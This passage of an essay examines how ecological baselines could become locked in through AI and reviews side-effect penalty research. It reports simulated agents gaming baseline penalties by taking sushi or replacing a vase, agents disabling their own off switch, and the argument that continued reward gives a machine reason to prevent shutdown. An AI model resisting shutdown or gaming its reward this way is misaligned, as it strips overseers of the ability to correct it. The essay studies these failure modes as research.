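Officials can rewrite a habitat metric if developers learn to game it. Lock-in means fixing a goal or value so that such corrections become very hard or impossible. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes value lock-in as an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to match people at all kinds of mental work would make this technically feasible. Human institutions drift because leaders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. A computer can keep exact copies of a goal and correct errors in them, and a preserved copy of the original system can decide how the goal applies in cases nobody foresaw.

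Finnveden and his co-authors consider periods of millions of years. But a fixed ecological baseline could do permanent damage within a century, which is long enough for trees to cover the prairies at Ozette.

### Four routes

A language model can pick up a baseline from its training data without anyone choosing it. Globaia's *earth is the training distribution* argues that general-purpose AI systems absorb the assumptions of the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly stable climate since the last ice age, from texts written on the assumption that seasons are steady. In *Beyond Human Values*, Morris and Peng add that such texts describe ecosystems by the services they provide to people. ChatGPT's tendency to recommend trees in the 2024 audit of restoration advice may have had a similar cause. This is probably the easiest route to reverse because companies replace their models often,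 but new models learn from much of the same text, so a bias could outlast any one of them.

Developers can also write a baseline into a model's objective. In *An Ecological Constitution for Artificial Intelligence*, Rogers (2026) proposes principles for governing AI that include numerical limits on damage to the planet. Rogers drafted it with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, systems of the kind it is meant to govern. A written objective is easy to read and criticize, but the baseline may be less visible in a program such as CAPTAIN, which counts losses only from the date its users enter.

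Software could also apply a legal standard. Suppose a water agency's software compares every application for a discharge permit with a river's reference and rejects those that would lower the river's class. After 20 years, few staff may know how to work out a different reference, and factories will have invested based on the old one. Parliament could still change the standard, but doing so would be much harder than at the start. Morris and Peng expect early choices about AI to become defaults that are hard to change in this way, though they argue from the history of environmental law, not from evidence about AI.

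An irreversible act fixes a baseline even if people later revise every document that defines it. The old species list for São Tomé treated the island's cobra as introduced, but genetic results showed that it was native while the snake still survived there. An AI working from the old list, with the means to kill every cobra, might have done so before those results arrived.

### Penalties for changing things

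AI researchers came across the choice of baseline while working on a different problem, how to stop a machine from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for changing the surroundings:

reward = r − β × d(s, b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, b is a baseline state, d is the distance between s and b, and β is the weight given to that distance. An integrity score is based on much the same comparison. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline in such work is used to measure a machine's impact, not to judge its performance. But a machine that gets more reward when the world is near a baseline has a reason to keep it there, whatever the designer intended.

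Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, using simulated vases and sushi. A meadow can show what each might mean in ecology. Suppose seedlings cover another 10% of the meadow's original area each year unless somebody cuts them, and the distance from the baseline is the difference in the percentage of open ground. These are the penalties in the fifth year.

| Baseline | What the machine's effect is measured against | Penalty if it has cut the seedlings every year | Penalty if it has never cut them |
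|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The meadow when the machine arrived, 100% open | 0 | 50 |
| Inaction | The meadow if the machine had never acted, 50% open | 50 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | The meadow if the machine had done nothing this year, 90% or 50% open | 10 | 0 |

With the starting-state baseline, a machine sent only to mend a fence would get more reward if it also cut seedlings, blocking a natural change that nobody had asked it to stop. In the simulation, a program crossed a room while a belt carried sushi towards a hungry customer. With this baseline and either of two measures of lost options, the program took the sushi off the belt, because eating it could not be undone.

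The inaction baseline is counterfactual, like those in biodiversity offsets. Here it is the young forest that would have grown if the machine had done nothing. If the machine gets a one-time reward for clearing the trees, it may do best to collect the reward and then plant new ones. In the simulation, a program earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With most of the distance measures, the program then put the vase back on the belt.

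The stepwise baseline penalizes each year's cutting only once, so the machine gains nothing by replanting, but it misses delayed harm. Suppose the machine digs a ditch to get a mower onto wet ground, and the meadow dries out over the next ten years. In each later year, the drying would continue even if the machine did nothing, so the machine receives no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by forecasting the future with and without an action, and penalizing the difference at the time of the action.

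The desired behaviour scored 1 and the undesired behaviour scored 0. Programs with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, while those whose baseline led them to take the sushi or replace the vase scored 0. A badly chosen baseline was therefore worse than no penalty. The programs could forecast perfectly in these tiny worlds, so the results show that the incentives can arise, but not how often they would in a real landscape.

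The distance measure has ecological consequences too. The one that Krakovna and colleagues introduced is the average loss of reachability:

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, i) − R(s, i), 0)

R(s, i) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the machine could get from state s to state i, and N is the number of possible states. If a species dies out, every state that includes it becomes unreachable, so the measure penalizes extinction heavily. It would also penalize wiping out the mosquitoes that carry malaria to Maui's honeycreepers. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but somebody has to choose the weights.

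### What followed

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) returned to measuring inaction from the beginning. They describe a robot that has to open a door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and a forecast, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to close it. The machine in the meadow would likewise have no reason to fill in its ditch.

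Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that neither baseline was good enough. The inaction baseline can encourage filling the ditch, which is desirable, but it can also encourage replanting the trees, which is not. The stepwise baseline encourages neither. They also noted that inaction can be dangerous, as when a program that is driving a car stops steering. Similarly, if a machine took over the burning of a prairie from the people who used to do it and then did nothing, the prairie would change.

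One way to stop the replanting is to keep rewarding the machine for as long as the meadow stays open. Lindner and colleagues object that the machine would then lose reward if anyone switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent a shutdown. An ordinary mistake about a baseline could then be locked in. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues observed a small version of this problem in a program that could disable its own off switch. With an inaction baseline, some versions that were penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while versions that were penalized for any change in their options did not.

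Researchers still use these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a more direct penalty to language-model agents that do favours for one another. Penalizing favours that harmed an absent team cut the harm rate among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

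### Giving AI ecological aims

Side-effect penalties only discourage change, whereas some researchers want AI to protect nature deliberately. *Biospheric AI* (Korecki, 2024) argues that AI should not harm the biosphere, because AI should not harm people and people depend on the biosphere. Korecki defines harm as a significant reduction in the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming" or, more simply, in the number of living beings it can support.

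Either reduction needs a starting point, and Korecki doesn't give one. On the simpler definition, as on Costanza's health index, fertilizing a clear lake might count as an improvement. Korecki would probably reject that result, and warns against using AI to optimize the biosphere while people understand it so poorly. Korecki prefers using AI to study ecosystems, and suggests that language models could represent ecosystems in legal disputes. But a model representing the prairies at Ozette would have to give the court an answer on whether they should become forest. Letting the trees spread closes some possibilities and opens others, so the definition doesn't determine the answer.

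"Earth alignment" has a clearer reference. Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, define it as aligning the development and use of AI to promote "planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". Under this principle, AI should help keep production and consumption within the planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct this. The boundaries are limits for nine global processes, such as climate change and biodiversity loss, and people have already crossed six of them. Gaffney and colleagues also want AI to support social trust and avoid concentrating power.

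Scientists set the planetary boundaries largely by reference to the Holocene, so Earth alignment assumes a Holocene baseline for the planet as a whole. It leaves local baselines open, since the planet would be about equally stable with prairie or forest at Ozette. That seems right for a principle meant for governments, companies and investors, but it gives a park manager little guidance. Gaffney and colleagues also expect the definition may evolve. Rogers would write boundary thresholds into the rules for AI systems themselves, which would make the thresholds harder to ignore but might also make them more difficult to revise.

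Morris and Peng propose "Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback". Developers already train models on how people judge the models' answers, and this method would add data from sources such as environmental sensors, the planetary boundaries and Indigenous knowledge. The AI would then show people the trade-offs instead of a single best plan. Morris and Peng accept that nobody can combine carbon levels, extinctions and water shortages into one training signal without making value judgements. A reader commented that it was unclear whether the Earth "wants" to stay the same or to change.

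Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017), in *Designing Autonomy*, came closest to doing without a historical baseline. They asked whether a deep-learning system could keep ecological processes independent at chosen sites without direct human intervention. Conservationists already use partly automated machines to sow seed and eradicate invasive species. The proposal takes freedom from human control as its reference, and Harvard's Graduate School of Design, where Cantrell worked, describes the resulting "new wild" as a novel ecosystem.

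The machine would still need some basis for choosing which changes to prevent. Removing an introduced grass would mean controlling the site, but the plants already growing there may disappear if the grass is left alone. Whichever changes the machine prevents, its choices amount to a reference, and in a deep-learning system that reference might be spread across millions of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), a reply to the proposal, calls for openness about such systems. Publishing the software might not reveal the reference, but a list of every plant and animal the machine had removed would show a good deal of it.

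### Keeping a baseline open to change

A machine could be uncertain about its baseline. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the meadow should be entirely open and a 40% chance that it should be entirely forest. If x is the percentage of open ground and the penalty grows in proportion to distance, the expected penalty is

0.6 × (100 − x) + 0.4 × x

This is lowest when x is 100, so the machine keeps the whole meadow open, just as it would if it were certain. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the expected penalty is

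0.6 × (100 − x)² + 0.4 × x²

The lowest point is now at 60% open ground, which matches neither baseline. Uncertainty helps more if the machine expects to learn which baseline people prefer and avoids acts that would make either one unattainable. Even then, it can consider only the baselines on its list. Krakovna and colleagues mention a method for making a program consider several possible goals, but it assumes that the original goal was correct in the program's training environment. If the training landscape had already lost its wolves, every candidate goal might leave them out.

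Another remedy is to reward a machine for preserving options. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues do this by imagining that somebody will later give the machine an unknown task in the same place. It earns extra reward for being able to do many such tasks, so it avoids closing off possibilities. On its own, this gives the machine a reason to interfere with other people, for example by taking away food they are about to eat. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give credit for a future task only if the task would also have been possible had the machine followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. In a world without chance events, the credit is

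min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1, n is the number of steps the machine would need to complete the task, and m is the number it would have needed under the default policy.

This filter has a serious drawback for conservation. Suppose a butterfly will disappear from the meadow in ten years if nobody helps it. After that, the default policy could never produce a meadow with the butterfly, so the machine gets no credit for that future even if it saves the butterfly. Removing the filter would restore the reason to save the butterfly, but also the reason to take people's food. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default policy to the designer. For the butterfly, continued mowing would be a better default than doing nothing, but the designer would have to decide in advance that the meadow should stay open.

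A law can also require people to review a baseline on a fixed schedule. Morris and Peng cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its scientific panels regularly assessed the atmosphere, and governments used their findings to tighten the limits. By contrast, governments fully met none of the 20 global biodiversity targets set for 2020. The comparison is only modest evidence for scheduled revision, because the ozone treaty also restricted trade and addressed a problem that scientists could trace to particular chemicals. Revision can also weaken a target, though a law could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to keep publishing the score against the old baseline.

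Giving local people authority would make it less likely that one baseline applied everywhere. In New Zealand, a 2017 law made the Whanganui River a legal person and appointed two representatives to speak for it. The process that gave a port permission to dredge in 2025 had to take the river's legal standing into account, though the work went ahead. An Indian court also declared two rivers legal persons in 2017, but it appointed serving government officials as their guardians, and the Supreme Court suspended the order four months later. Morris and Peng conclude that representatives need clear powers and independence from the interests they are meant to restrain.

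Lindner and colleagues describe a method that would fit this approach, in which a program asks a person which features of its surroundings it may change. At Ozette, the program could ask the Makah before clearing or burning anything. Local control would provide less protection if every community took advice from the same language model, because they might all end up with the same baseline. A local body can also make an irreversible mistake or ignore people downstream.

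### Whether lock-in is the greater danger

Lasting lock-in may be unlikely. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that it would be feasible, but their clearest case is an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create and defend. Governments have adopted a global goal of ecosystem integrity without agreeing what integrity means, and they often change environmental rules, so they seem far from enforcing a single baseline for centuries. The more realistic risks are smaller, such as permit software that an agency can no longer afford to replace, or an eradication on one island.

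AI developers also expect to revise the documents that guide their models. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its 2026 constitution for Claude that it intended to change the document as its understanding improved. Such a document is therefore less likely to fix an ecological baseline permanently. But Morris and Peng object that Anthropic writes and enforces its constitution alone, with no way for outsiders to contest it. They compare it with Ecuador's constitution, which lets anyone bring a case on nature's behalf. Courts there upheld nature's rights in nine of at least twelve cases between 2008 and 2016. People living with the effects of a poor ecological baseline would have no similar right to make an AI company revise it.

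A more serious objection is that people afraid of choosing the wrong baseline could end up choosing none. *RLVP* (2026) found that programs trained only on penalties, with no reward for completing a task, stopped completing the task in every run. An agency that cared only about avoiding lock-in could likewise fail to act. If it waited for agreement on which past state Hawaii's forests should resemble, avian malaria might drive more honeycreeper species to extinction in the meantime.

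The risk of extinction is therefore a good reason to adopt a provisional baseline and act on it. Managers who keep the meadow open for ten years and then decide they wanted forest have mostly lost time, but if they let it become forest and the butterfly dies out, they can't undo the loss. The comparison doesn't always favour action, since eradicating the São Tomé cobra would also have been irreversible. But it gives managers a reason to do work that may prove unnecessary to keep a species alive while they argue about the baseline.

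MacAskill accepts that preventing a harmful lock-in may require making some institutions hard to change. One possible safeguard is a rule that no machine may remove the last population of a species from an island until a named person has checked the evidence that the species is introduced and has approved the removal. This rule would have given the cobra some protection, even though people thought it was foreign. It would also delay the removal of rats or mosquitoes that really were introduced, and on Maui a delay of even one breeding season could lead to the loss of birds. The rule would need a deadline for the decision, and somebody would have to choose what happens to the animals if no decision is made by then.
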